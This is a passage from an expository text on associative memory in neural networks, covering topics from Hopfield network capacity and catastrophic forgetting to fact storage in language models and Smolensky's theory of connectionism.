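A single multiplication also can't select one stored item when a cue mixes two. Suppose a linear memory has learned to produce O₁ from S₁ and O₂ from S₂. Given a cue made of 0.6 S₁ and 0.4 S₂, it returns 0.6 O₁ plus 0.4 O₂, which is usually meaningless. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield wanted a memory that would choose O₁. His example was a bibliographic reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. A content-addressable memory should return the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally also when the name is misspelled "Vannier".

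Hopfield used the matrix above, without self-connections, but let the units act on their inputs again and again. A unit picked at random adds up its weighted input from the others. It switches to 1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if the sum is negative. Then another unit does the same, and so on until nothing changes. (Hopfield's own units took the values 0 and 1, and he noted that using 1 and −1 doubles the number of memories at a given accuracy.) To show that the process stops, he defined an energy:

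$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

where *s_i* is the state of unit *i*. When unit *i* changes, the energy changes by minus the size of the step times the unit's input. The step always has the same sign as the input, so the energy can only fall. This argument needs the weight from *i* to *j* to equal the weight from *j* to *i*, which the Hebb rule guarantees. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must come to rest in one from which no single change lowers the energy. The harmony in Smolensky's theory is a closely related quantity with the opposite sign.

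If crosstalk is weak, the stored patterns are stable states, and the network settles into one of them when it starts from a damaged version. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five patterns, the network found the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when the cue had up to five wrong units, and about 20% of the time when it had 12. From random starting points, 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, which is always stable too, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

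When Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 100 units, they were almost always stable. When he stored 15, about half led to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. He concluded that recall breaks down at about 0.15*N* patterns, where *N* is the number of units. He also found that the weights need not be precise. If each weight keeps only its sign, the memory still holds about 64% as many patterns at the same error rate.

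In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate that the limit for a very large network of *N* units is 0.138*N* patterns. Just below the limit, the network settles into states that differ from the stored patterns in about 1.5% of their units. Above it, the states close to the stored patterns all disappear at once. In *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation* (1987), they reported that simulated networks above the limit still settled into states that somewhat resembled the stored pattern, but with too many errors for useful recall.

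Feedback causes the sudden collapse. At 138 patterns in 1,000 units, the formula for a single multiplication predicts that about 0.35% of the units will be wrong, a quarter of the error after settling. Each wrong unit weakens the correct signal at all the others and adds to the crosstalk, so a few more units go wrong. The errors stop spreading if the number of patterns is below the limit, but above it they multiply until the pattern is lost. Settling can therefore destroy a good cue in an overloaded memory, even though it repairs damaged cues when the memory is lightly loaded.

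Fewer patterns can be stored if recall must be perfect. A given pattern is stable without any errors only while the number of patterns stays below *N*/(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of units and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 units, the limit is 72 patterns. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) notes in its review of the standard model that this limit halves if all the patterns must be perfect at the same time.

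### Sparse patterns and more locations

In random patterns of 1 and −1, about half the units are in each state, but David Willshaw's memory, one of the early Edinburgh models, works best when very few units are active. It stores pairs of patterns in weights that are either 0 or 1. A weight changes to 1 the first time the two units it connects are active in the same pair, and it stays at 1. At recall, an output unit becomes active if it receives input from every active input unit. The correct output units always meet this condition, so the only possible errors are extra active units.

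A network with 1,000 input units and 1,000 output units has a million weights. If ten input units and ten output units are active in each pair of patterns, each pair sets 100 weights to 1, and after about 6,900 random pairs half of all the weights are 1. At that point, an output unit that should be off comes on only if ten particular weights are all 1. The probability of this is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so each recall turns on about one unit that should be off. If half the units were active in every pattern, three pairs would set more than half the weights to 1. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, cites Willshaw's general result that a distributed memory can avoid crosstalk if the number of active units is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of units.

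Willshaw's sparse memory in this example stores fifty times as many items as Hopfield's, 6,900 pairs compared with 138 patterns, but only about twice as much information per connection, because each sparse pattern contains less information. Specifying which ten of 1,000 units are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying a random pattern of 1s and −1s across 1,000 units takes 1,000 bits. Willshaw's memory therefore holds roughly 0.54 bits per connection, and Hopfield's holds about 0.28 at its limit.

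Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory instead keeps long, dense patterns and adds hardware. The standard version, as French describes it, has a million storage locations, each with a random 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters. To write a 1,000-bit word, the memory selects every location whose address differs from the word in at most 450 bits, about 1,000 locations in all. At each selected location, it adds one to the counter for every 1 in the word and subtracts one from the counter for every 0. To read a word, it selects locations near the cue in the same way, adds up their counters at each position, and turns positive totals into 1s and negative totals into 0s.

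A second random word shares only about one location with the first. When the memory reads back a word, the 1,000 locations that hold it all push each total in the right direction, while every other stored word adds random noise of about one. By 100,000 words, this noise adds up to several hundred, enough to cause errors, and French puts saturation at somewhat under this number. A capacity of 100,000 words is over 700 times that of a Hopfield network with patterns of the same length. However, Kanerva's memory has a billion counters, about 2,000 times as many as the connections between 1,000 units, and at saturation it stores about 0.1 bits in each. Its design allows more memories without longer patterns, but it doesn't use each weight more efficiently.

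### Sharper energy functions and attention

Apart from constants, Hopfield's energy is minus the sum of the squared dot products between the current state and each stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield argue that the square is the source of the trouble: the energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so many memories contribute to it on a similar scale. They replaced the square with a higher power:

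$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \left(p^{\mu}\cdot s\right)^{n}$$

With *n* = 2 this is the standard model. Suppose that 1,000 units are in the state of one stored pattern, which has a dot product of 1,000 with itself and about 32 with any other random pattern. If one unit flips, each dot product changes by 2. Under the square, the term for the right memory changes by about 4,000 and the term for another memory by about 126, a ratio of 32 to 1. Under the cube, the changes are about 6 million and 10,000, a ratio of nearly 600 to 1. The disturbances from different memories have random signs, so their total grows only as the square root of their number. The number of memories the network can tolerate therefore grows as the square of this ratio. For perfect recall, Krotov and Hopfield obtain

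$$K_{\max} \approx \frac{N^{\,n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}$$

where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to 2*n* − 3. With 1,000 units, the square allows 72 patterns and the cube about 24,000.

Cubing the dot products also works for the four patterns over three units that the delta rule could not learn. The stored pattern (1, 1, −1) has dot products of −1, −1, −1 and 3 with the four patterns, while the state (1, 1, 1), which is not stored, has dot products of −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the standard energy is the same for both states. The cubes add up to 24 for the stored pattern and −24 for the other state.

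These gains require many more connections. When multiplied out, the cubic energy needs a weight for every set of three units, or about 166 million weights for 1,000 units, compared with about 500,000 for the pairs in the quadratic energy. At the limit for perfect recall, both versions store about 0.14 bits per weight. If some errors are allowed, *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory* (2025) puts the cubic version's limit at about 84,000 patterns for a network of this size, nearly twice as many per weight as in the standard model. It also finds that the network can recover a pattern from a considerably damaged cue, even when the energy uses a high power.

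Such a memory can also be built from hidden units and ordinary connections between pairs of units. In Krotov and Hopfield's 2021 design, the number of memories grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden units, so the design is close to a local code. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. The memories in such a network can't all be unrelated, because its weights could not specify that many arbitrary patterns.

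*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* went further than powers and used an exponential function in the energy. The number of stable patterns then grows exponentially with the number of units, up to about 2^(*N*/2). At that maximum the network can no longer repair a damaged cue, but with a smaller exponential number it still can. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this memory to patterns with continuous values. If the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix *X* and the current state is ξ, one step of recall is

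$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\beta X^{T}\xi\right)$$

The memory takes the dot product of the state with every stored pattern and multiplies each by a constant β. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The new state is the average of the stored patterns, weighted by these shares. If the results for two patterns are 8 and 4, their shares are 98% and 2%, so one step nearly completes the recall.

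Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided the patterns have a fixed length and random directions. In their example with 20 dimensions and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the guaranteed number is only seven. With 100 dimensions and the same settings, it is more than 40 billion.

This update is also the formula for attention in a transformer. The query, which is the vector at one position in the text, replaces the state, and the keys, which are vectors from the available positions, replace the stored patterns. The output is an average of other vectors, called values, computed from the same positions. When several keys match the query about equally well, the output blends their values. Ramsauer and colleagues found this blending in many attention heads, the separate copies of the mechanism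 within each layer. Heads in the first layers tended to average over all available positions, and heads in higher layers over smaller groups.

The equation does not show that transformers store their knowledge in this kind of memory. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (2022) objects that a modern Hopfield network stores its patterns separately, and that these patterns have no direct relation to the transformer's weights. Attention retrieves items from the current text using one key for each position, so it does not superpose them in storage.

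Some recent language models replace this growing list of keys and values with a matrix *S* of fixed size, and crosstalk returns. The simplest versions add the product of each new key and value to the matrix, which is the Hebb rule. Others use the delta rule. In a layer called Gated DeltaNet, as *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) sets it out, each new key *k* and value *v* lead to three steps:

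$$r = S^{T}k, \qquad \Delta v = \beta\,(v - r), \qquad S \leftarrow g\,S + k\,\Delta v^{T}$$

The layer reads the matrix's current value for the key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes a correction. Here β sets the size of the correction, and *g* controls how much older content fades. Suppose the matrix holds *v*₁ under a key of length 1, and a new value *v*₂ arrives with the same key. If β and *g* are both 1, the delta rule leaves *v*₂ in the matrix, whereas simple addition leaves *v*₁ + *v*₂. According to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 add new associations to a fading matrix, while the DeltaNet family writes corrections.

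### Facts in the weights of language models

Any knowledge a model has before it reads input text must be in its trained weights. The simplest representation of this knowledge is again a single matrix, which might link cities to countries, with a random vector for each. Multiplying a city's vector by the matrix gives an output vector, and the dot product of that output with each country's vector is the country's score. The matrix has stored the fact if the right country scores highest. This is an easier requirement than Hopfield's, since the output only has to be closer to the right item than to any other item on a fixed list.

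*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large matrix of this kind, with *N* rows and *N* columns, can store *K* associations if *N*² is greater than 2*K* ln *K*, but not if *N*² is smaller. The logarithm arises because the right answer must score higher than every wrong one. If the right answer scores about 1, each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about √*K*/*N*. The highest of *K* such scores is about √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations above zero. Setting this highest score equal to the right answer's score of 1 gives *N*² = 2*K* ln *K*.

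The Hebb rule needs *N*² to exceed 8*K* ln *K*, so it stores about a quarter as many associations as the best weights. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard explain the difference in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026). Under the Hebb rule, the scores of the right answers vary as much as those of the wrong ones, so some right answers score low by chance. The best weights give every right answer a score just above the highest that a wrong answer is likely to reach. Barnfield and colleagues achieved this in their proof by storing most associations with the Hebb rule and using a small reserved part of the matrix to repair those that failed.

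For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the formulas give about 46,000 associations with the best weights and 13,000 with the Hebb rule. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large matrices, and Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of practical size hold somewhat more. Choosing one of 46,000 answers takes about 15 bits, so the best matrix stores 0.72 bits per weight. Giorlandino and colleagues also replaced the matrix with two linear layers and a narrower layer between them. When the middle layer is a quarter as wide as the input, the network has half as many weights as the full matrix but holds about 62% as many associations.

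Trained language models store more than this. Their feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, act as memories that return a value for a key, and researchers have located and edited individual facts in them, according to the review in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). An early estimate, based on invented facts, put a transformer's capacity at about 2 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured the most that models of different sizes could memorize and found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83. Precision beyond a certain point adds little, much as Hopfield found when he kept only the signs of his weights. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.72 bits of the single matrix, because a transformer has nonlinear layers and can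 learn its key and answer vectors, while the matrix used random ones.

Researchers have also constructed feed-forward layers by formula instead of training them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block can store *F* facts with a number of weights proportional to *F* log *F*, the same growth as for the single matrix. The constructed layers needed at most three times as many weights as trained ones to store the same number of facts. An earlier paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), reported a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how well the rest of the transformer can use them.

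Real facts also differ in how often they occur in the training text. In a matrix memory, storing a pattern twice doubles its signal, so crosstalk obscures frequent items less than rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applied this reasoning to scholarly references. Across 16 language models, the quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of the logarithm of the model's size and the logarithm of the topic's frequency in the training data. At the bottom of the curve the models invented references from a template, and at the top recall levelled off. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in recall quality. A signal competing with crosstalk would produce this shape, but other mechanisms that help models learn frequent facts better could produce a similar one.

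A model can also fail to recall facts long before its weights are full. *Engram Injection* (2026) describes training new facts into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished language model, while holding the amount of training fixed. Recall was perfect for up to 20 facts but fell to 88% at 60 and 39% at 150. The adapter takes up about 32 megabytes, so even at one bit per weight it should have room for many thousands of short facts. More likely, the fixed amount of training could not fit so many facts into shared weights without interference. When each fact was stored separately, at about 220 kilobytes apiece, recall stayed perfect at 150 facts, though by then the separate store was about as large as the adapter.

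## What shared storage does to memory: prototypes, confusions, damage and forgetting

When every experience changes the same weights, the features that experiences share add up, and those peculiar to one experience tend to cancel out. This was relevant to a disagreement among psychologists about what people store. Around 1970, Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people distorted versions of a prototype pattern. Under some conditions, people then classified the prototype more accurately than the versions they had studied. Many psychologists concluded that people store an abstract summary of a category and rely little on memories of single experiences.

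By the 1980s, others thought that memory might store each experience separately and combine them only at recall. People identify a briefly flashed word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit is smaller if they heard it rather than read it. A summary that left out how the word was met would not explain this difference. However, separate storage seems to need unlimited room and a way of searching it.

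### Prototypes from single experiences

McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that memory combines experiences when it stores them. They imagined a boy who sees many dogs, each only once and each with a different name. They simulated this with a module of 24 units, 8 for the name and 16 for the dog's appearance. The prototype dog was a random pattern of 1s and −1s over the 16 visual units. Each of the 50 dogs was a copy of the prototype in which every element had a 0.2 chance of changing sign, and each was paired with a new random name. After each dog, the module adjusted its weights by the delta rule. Most of the adjustment then decayed, but a small part was permanent.

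The module ended up responding more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it, and could complete the prototype from a part. The plain Hebb rule shows why. Two visual units keep the relation they have in the prototype if neither changes sign or both do, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So 68% of the dogs push the weight between them in the prototype's direction and 32% push it the other way, a net gain of 36% of full strength. Over 50 dogs, chance variation in this figure is about 13%, so nearly all the weights get the right sign. A visual unit and a name unit agree only half the time, so their weight gains nothing on average, and the module learned no name for the prototype. (About 3% of random distortions leave all 16 elements unchanged, so one or two of the 50 dogs may have matched the prototype exactly, but the module did not need them.)

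The same weights can hold several prototypes. In the next simulation the boy sees dogs, cats and bagels and hears the right word each time. The visual prototypes for dog and cat had a correlation of 0.5, the bagel was orthogonal to both, and the three names were orthogonal to one another. This time every element of both name and appearance had a 0.1 chance of changing sign. After 50 rounds, each name produced the correct visual prototype and vice versa, with every sign right and no visible mixing of dog and cat. The module had more trouble with dog and cat early in training, and even at the end it gave a blend when the cue was a part that dogs and cats share. When McClelland and Rumelhart repeated the simulation without names, the module still learned the three kinds, although it was not given the number of kinds.

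The module can store individuals alongside the prototype if they recur. In a third simulation, the boy knows two dogs, Rover and Fido, and also sees unfamiliar dogs in the park that his father calls "dog". The module learned to retrieve all three appearances from their names and the names from the appearances, even though Rover differed from the prototype in only one visual element. The delta rule made this possible by building strong weights from that element to the name units that distinguish "Rover" from "dog".

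### Comparisons with human memory

McClelland and Rumelhart then simulated a set of experiments by Bruce Whittlesea, which looked like strong evidence that people store single experiences. Whittlesea had people copy letter strings that were distortions of a prototype string, and later tested how well they could identify the letters in briefly flashed strings. The model had 20 units, four for each of five letters. In the table, the figures for people are gains in the probability of identifying a letter, and those for the model are gains in response strength, doubled to put them on a similar scale.

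| Test strings | People, after 5 strings two letters off | Model, same training | People, after 15 strings two letters off | Model, same training | Model, after 5 strings one letter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | not tested | 0.24 | not tested | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| One letter off | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 (trained) |
| Two letters off | 0.23 (trained) | 0.29 (trained) | 0.16 (trained) | 0.18 (trained) | 0.12 |
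| Three letters off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | not tested |

After training on a few strings far from the prototype, both people and the model did best on the strings they had seen. After training on 15 different strings, each seen once, people no longer did better on the trained strings, and the model did best on the prototype. The model also did best on the prototype when the training strings were close to it. Whittlesea did not test that condition, but it resembles one of Posner and Keele's.

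Superposition alone would not produce the first of these results. The model's codes for different letters are orthogonal, so the overlap of two strings is the proportion of places in which they have the same letter. Under the Hebb rule, the response to a test string is proportional to the sum of its squared overlaps with the stored strings. The prototype shares three of its five letters with each of the five distant strings, which gives 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. A trained string matches itself completely but shares only one or two letters with each of the others, for a total of 1.4. A Hebbian memory would therefore respond more strongly to the prototype here too. The delta rule stops strengthening connections once they predict the shared letters correctly, so the remaining changes encode what makes each string different.

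Wherever people did better on one kind of string than another within an experiment, the model did too, but the sizes of the differences match less well. When Whittlesea trained people on strings three letters from the prototype, they gained 0.19 on those strings and 0.16 on strings one letter away, while the model gained 0.30 and 0.14.

A second comparison concerned repetition. According to a standard theory of the time, each familiar word has its own detector, called a logogen, which becomes easier to trigger after use. Salasoo, Shiffrin and Feustel had found that people at first need longer flashes to identify made-up words than real ones, but that the difference disappears after a few repetitions. The distributed model has no such detectors but showed the same convergence. It also responded most strongly to a pattern it had just processed, less to a new distortion of that pattern, and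 least to a familiar pattern it had not practiced recently.

One of the findings fits the logogen theory better. A year after practice, people identified the practised made-up words just as well as they identified real words, while practised real words no longer had an advantage over unpractised ones. This looks as if practice had created permanent detectors for the made-up words but made existing detectors more sensitive only briefly. McClelland and Rumelhart did not simulate this finding. They suggested that made-up words become strongly tied to the setting in which people learn them, and predicted that people would identify them less well than real words in a different setting. They claimed to match only the general form of these data.

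The choice of code is a weak point in all these comparisons. Medin and Schwanenflugel had shown that people can learn categories that no weighted sum of separate features can distinguish. A model bound by the linear predictability constraint can learn these categories only if its code represents combinations of features, and McClelland and Rumelhart admitted that there were too many ways of designing such a code to know which was right.

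The simulations count against theories in which people store only prototypes, but they do not show that traces share the same weights, because a theory with separate traces makes the same predictions in most cases. McClelland and Rumelhart pointed out that existing separate-trace theories copy each event into memory, whereas in their model what an event adds depends on what the memory already predicts. This would help explain why people learn more from practice spread over time, since they forget a little between sessions, which leaves more error to correct. They accepted that convincing evidence of separate storage would refute their model.

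### Damage and relearning

Damage to a shared memory should weaken many items slightly instead of deleting one. Hinton and colleagues tested this on the network they had trained on 20 words. Removing any one word-set unit from its middle layer typically caused a few more errors on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed to produce the right meaning 140 times, and in 83 of those cases it produced the exact meaning of another word.

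Chance can't explain the 83, since the network's 30 feature units have about a billion possible patterns and only 19 belong to the other words. The connections among these units normally clean up a nearly correct meaning, but when the input is slightly wrong they can pull the network into another word's meaning. Hinton and colleagues compared this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows some brain injuries, in which a patient may see PEACH and say "apricot". The network suggests how someone could know enough about a word to find a close relative and yet be unable to say the word itself. It has no separate step for finding the word, only more or less accurate input to the feature units. The simulation supports this explanation only in outline, because its meanings were random sets of features, with no families such as fruit.

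Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the word-set units, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it, it improved much faster than it had at the same level of accuracy during the original learning. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the error rate on those words still fell substantially, even though the pairings of words and meanings were random, so the practised words contained no information about the others.

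A network with two weights and one output shows how this can happen. Suppose it has learned the right outputs for two words, whose input patterns are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and that noise then shifts the two weights by *d*₁ and *d*₂. The error on the second word is *d*₁. If the delta rule retrains the network on the first word alone, it changes both weights equally until their total error is zero, which means subtracting (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 from each. The error on the second word is now

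$$d_1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

If the two shifts are independent and equally large on average, practice on the first word halves the mean squared error on the second, because it removes part of the noise from a weight that both words use. This benefit depends on having learned both words before. In a network that starts from zero weights, with targets of 1 or −1 chosen at random, learning the first word raises the mean squared error on the second from 1 to 1.25.

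*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* found the same difference in networks with hidden units, where words left out of retraining recovered but new words did not benefit. The amount of recovery depended on how far the weights moved back towards their values after the original learning. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp proved for neural network models that such recovery necessarily follows from storing associations in distributed form. Their example is a person who relearns some words of a forgotten language and finds that others come back. In a network with separate weights for each word, practising one word would not remove the noise from the others.

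### Learning one thing after another

Shared weights cause much more trouble when a network stops practising what it already knows. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a back-propagation network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. When it knew them all, they trained it on the facts that involve a two. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's accuracy on the ones facts soon fell to 1%, and was zero after 15 rounds of training on the twos. People forgot gradually in an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which they learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

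McCloskey and Cohen tried different learning rates, more hidden units and longer initial training, among other changes, without solving the problem. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar forgetting in networks that learn to reproduce their input through a layer of hidden units. He presented items one after another and tested whether the network could distinguish them from new ones, as in a standard memory experiment. The network rapidly forgot well-learned items, and more learning sometimes made it worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones. One possible reason is that a network that gets better at copying its input in general also copies new items well, so they look familiar.

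The toy network that learned the smell of a rose shows the cause. It gives 1 for the rose and 0.5 for the peony, whose pattern overlaps the rose's by half. If the network is then trained to give 0 for the peony, the delta rule corrects the error of 0.5 by changing all four weights, and the response to the rose falls by half as much, to 0.75. Training on the peony alone does not correct this loss, because the rule uses only the error on the current item. If training alternates between the two flowers, each round reduces the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size, and the responses approach 1 for the rose and 0 for the peony.

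Weights that solve both tasks therefore exist, but training on the second task alone does not favor them. With the addition facts, many new items push the same weights in similar directions. Back-propagation also changes the connections into the hidden units, so an old problem such as 1 + 5 no longer produces the hidden pattern that the output weights were trained on. French calls the result "crosstalk with a vengeance". Ordinary crosstalk becomes serious as a memory fills up, but one new item can disrupt everything a back-propagation network has learned, even when the network is far from full.

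French argued that overlap between hidden patterns caused the forgetting, and tried to reduce it. At each training step, his method slightly raises the activation of the one or two most active hidden units, lowers the rest, and adjusts the incoming weights to make the change last. A network with eight hidden units learned 11 associations and then a new one. Without this method, it needed an average of 330 further training cycles to relearn one of the original associations. With one unit raised it needed 81, and with two it needed 53. The advantage shrank with three units and disappeared with four. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so 330 may understate how long the ordinary network took to relearn.

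French expected this method to reduce the network's ability to generalize somewhat, since generalization also comes from overlap. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) describes two other approaches. French used a second network to learn a prototype for each kind of response, and made the hidden patterns resemble their prototypes while staying apart from one another. Hetherington first trained the network on a large body of similar items, so that its weights already held useful knowledge when it began learning the new ones. The simplest remedy is to keep training the network on old items while it learns new ones, but this requires a separate record of the old items.

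### Two learning systems

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the brain does keep such a record. In their theory, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, changes its connections only slightly with each experience. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in sparse patterns that overlap little. It later reactivates these patterns, for example during sleep, and each reactivation makes another small change to the connections in the neocortex. New memories thus reach the neocortex mixed with other material.

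In this account, learning is slow so that each weight reflects the whole set of training examples instead of the latest one, a benefit that would be lost if the network learned each example in a single step. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on statements about living things, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly, going through the whole set 500 times in small steps. The network learned similar hidden patterns for things with similar properties, though its inputs gave no hint of which things were alike.

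Most of the evidence comes from damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it. The patient HM, who lost large parts of this system in an operation, could form hardly any new memories of events but still remembered the distant past. Patients like him struggle to learn arbitrary pairs of words, but they can learn to trace a figure in a mirror. They are also as good as other people at judging whether a new item comes from the same prototype as items they have studied. A memory made of small, superimposed changes should retain roughly these abilities without a fast store.

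These patients also lose memories from before the injury, mainly recent ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Experiments on animals show that the memory outside the hippocampus grows stronger after learning. In two studies, rats whose lesions came within a day of learning performed at chance, while those whose lesions came later did much better. These results rule out the idea that every memory has a hippocampal copy that fades quickly and a weaker cortical copy that stays the same, which would also explain the patients' losses.

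The evidence for reactivation was less complete. Recordings from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time showed that cells that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together during later sleep. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. Their explanation of why the brain has two systems also assumes that the neocortex would suffer the same interference as a back-propagation network if it learned quickly.

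The theory keeps the 1985 account of how general knowledge forms, but not the idea that one shared set of weights is enough for memory. Memories of specific events depend at first on traces that the hippocampus keeps largely separate.

### Language models trained in stages

A language model is first trained on a vast mixture of text, which amounts to interleaved learning. Later stages use narrower material, such as examples of how to follow instructions, and the model can lose earlier abilities, as the addition network did. The loss is usually partial and varies with the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that learned a new task by imitating supplied answers with models that learned it through rewards for their own answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with rewards kept considerably more of their earlier abilities.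 Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from those it would have given before.

Some of what looks like forgetting may be reversible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that performance often falls because the model's way of applying its knowledge to a task is disturbed, not because the knowledge is lost. The first few steps of training on a new task can cause this disturbance, and keeping the lower layers fixed reduced it substantially. Hinton's damaged network was in a similar state. Its accuracy had dropped by a third, but its weights were still close enough to a good solution that a little retraining on some words also restored others.

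Developers can also mix older material into the new training, an old remedy called rehearsal. Or they can store each new fact separately, as in *Engram Injection*. Such a store resembles the fast system in the two-system theory, but without the slow transfer into shared weights, it grows with every fact and doesn't extract what the facts have in common.

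## Smolensky's argument for a level below concepts

A network that learns what dogs look like, or forgets addition facts, is a model of one task. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky asked what general theory of the mind such models belong to. He proposed that most skilled thinking is numerical computation over units that stand for something finer than the concepts people are aware of. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 35 short commentaries, and the commentators disputed nearly every step.

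He did not argue that the proposal is true. Other connectionists had made that case, he wrote, and his own aim was to formulate the view clearly enough for people to assess it. The first six sections of the article amount to this argument:

1. People can consciously follow explicit rules, and a program whose symbols stand for the concepts they are using describes this well.
2. Most skilled behaviour does not come from consciously following rules, so the process behind it need not resemble such a program.
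3. That process is a network. Its state is a list of activations, which change according to numerical equations, and its knowledge lies in the weights.
4. Operations this simple can handle complex tasks only if each concept is a distributed pattern and not a single unit.
5. The equations describe the units exactly, but a theorist can usually work out only approximately how whole patterns affect one another.
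6. A complete, formal and precise description of the process is therefore generally feasible only in terms of units, and not in terms of concepts.
7. According to the symbolic paradigm, such a description exists in terms of concepts, so the two accounts are incompatible.

The third premise, that a network produces skilled behaviour, is an assumption. Most of the article is about what follows from it.

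### Conscious rules and intuition

Smolensky began with knowledge that people share, such as scientific laws, statutes and the rules of an organization. Many people need access to this knowledge, beginners must be able to use it, and people must be able to check one another's conclusions. Step-by-step instructions in words meet these needs. Smolensky called the capacity to carry them out the conscious rule interpreter, and described it as a virtual machine, which is a machine defined by the programs it runs rather than by its hardware. Alan Turing's theory of computation had formalized instructions that a person can follow one at a time, and an ordinary computer follows them faster and without mistakes. So it makes sense that conventional programs are good models of students who solve physics problems by applying textbook rules.

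An experienced physicist often sees the answer without going through the rules. The knowledge behind this is private, not entirely reliable and dependent on long experience, so it has none of the properties that make verbal rules useful to a community. Smolensky called whatever produces such behaviour the intuitive processor. He attributed to it perception, practised movement, fluent speech, hunches in problem solving and games, and presumably all animal behaviour.

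Symbolic modellers had generally assumed that the intuitive processor works like the conscious one, but without awareness. Smolensky rejected this assumption, which he called the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, intuition carries out rules in sequence, and the symbols in those rules stand for roughly the concepts people consciously use for the task. The physicist's hunch would then come from rules much like the student's, perhaps compiled into a faster form.

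Smolensky gave three reasons why connectionists tended to reject the hypothesis. The artificial intelligence programs built on it seemed too brittle and inflexible to model human experts. Expressing people's knowledge as rules seemed impractical in many areas, such as common sense. And the hypothesis had contributed almost nothing to understanding how the brain represents knowledge.

Smolensky offered these only as reasons to try another approach. He noted that several leading connectionists had spent years trying to make rule-based models work. He also called their preference for networks a "hunch", and thought a substantial test of it was probably at least a decade away. The first two reasons concern the programs of the time, and better programs might have made them obsolete. The third carried little weight with symbolic theorists, most of whom did not expect a theory of thinking to explain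 the brain.

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1987) found a subsymbolic level plausible enough to be worth exploring. He was exploring the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols, and he remarked that neither he nor Smolensky was arguing for his own conjecture. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), written after the exchange, McCarthy added that "brittleness" has no single meaning. Networks seemed to him to fix only one kind, by reaching partial conclusions where a rule-based program would fail. They still lacked what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take new kinds of fact into account without being rebuilt.

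### Simple operations and complex meanings

In place of rules carried out in sequence, Smolensky put a dynamical system, which is a list of numbers that changes over time according to differential equations. Physicists describe the motion of planets in this way. Here the numbers are the activations of the units, and a simple equation of the right kind is

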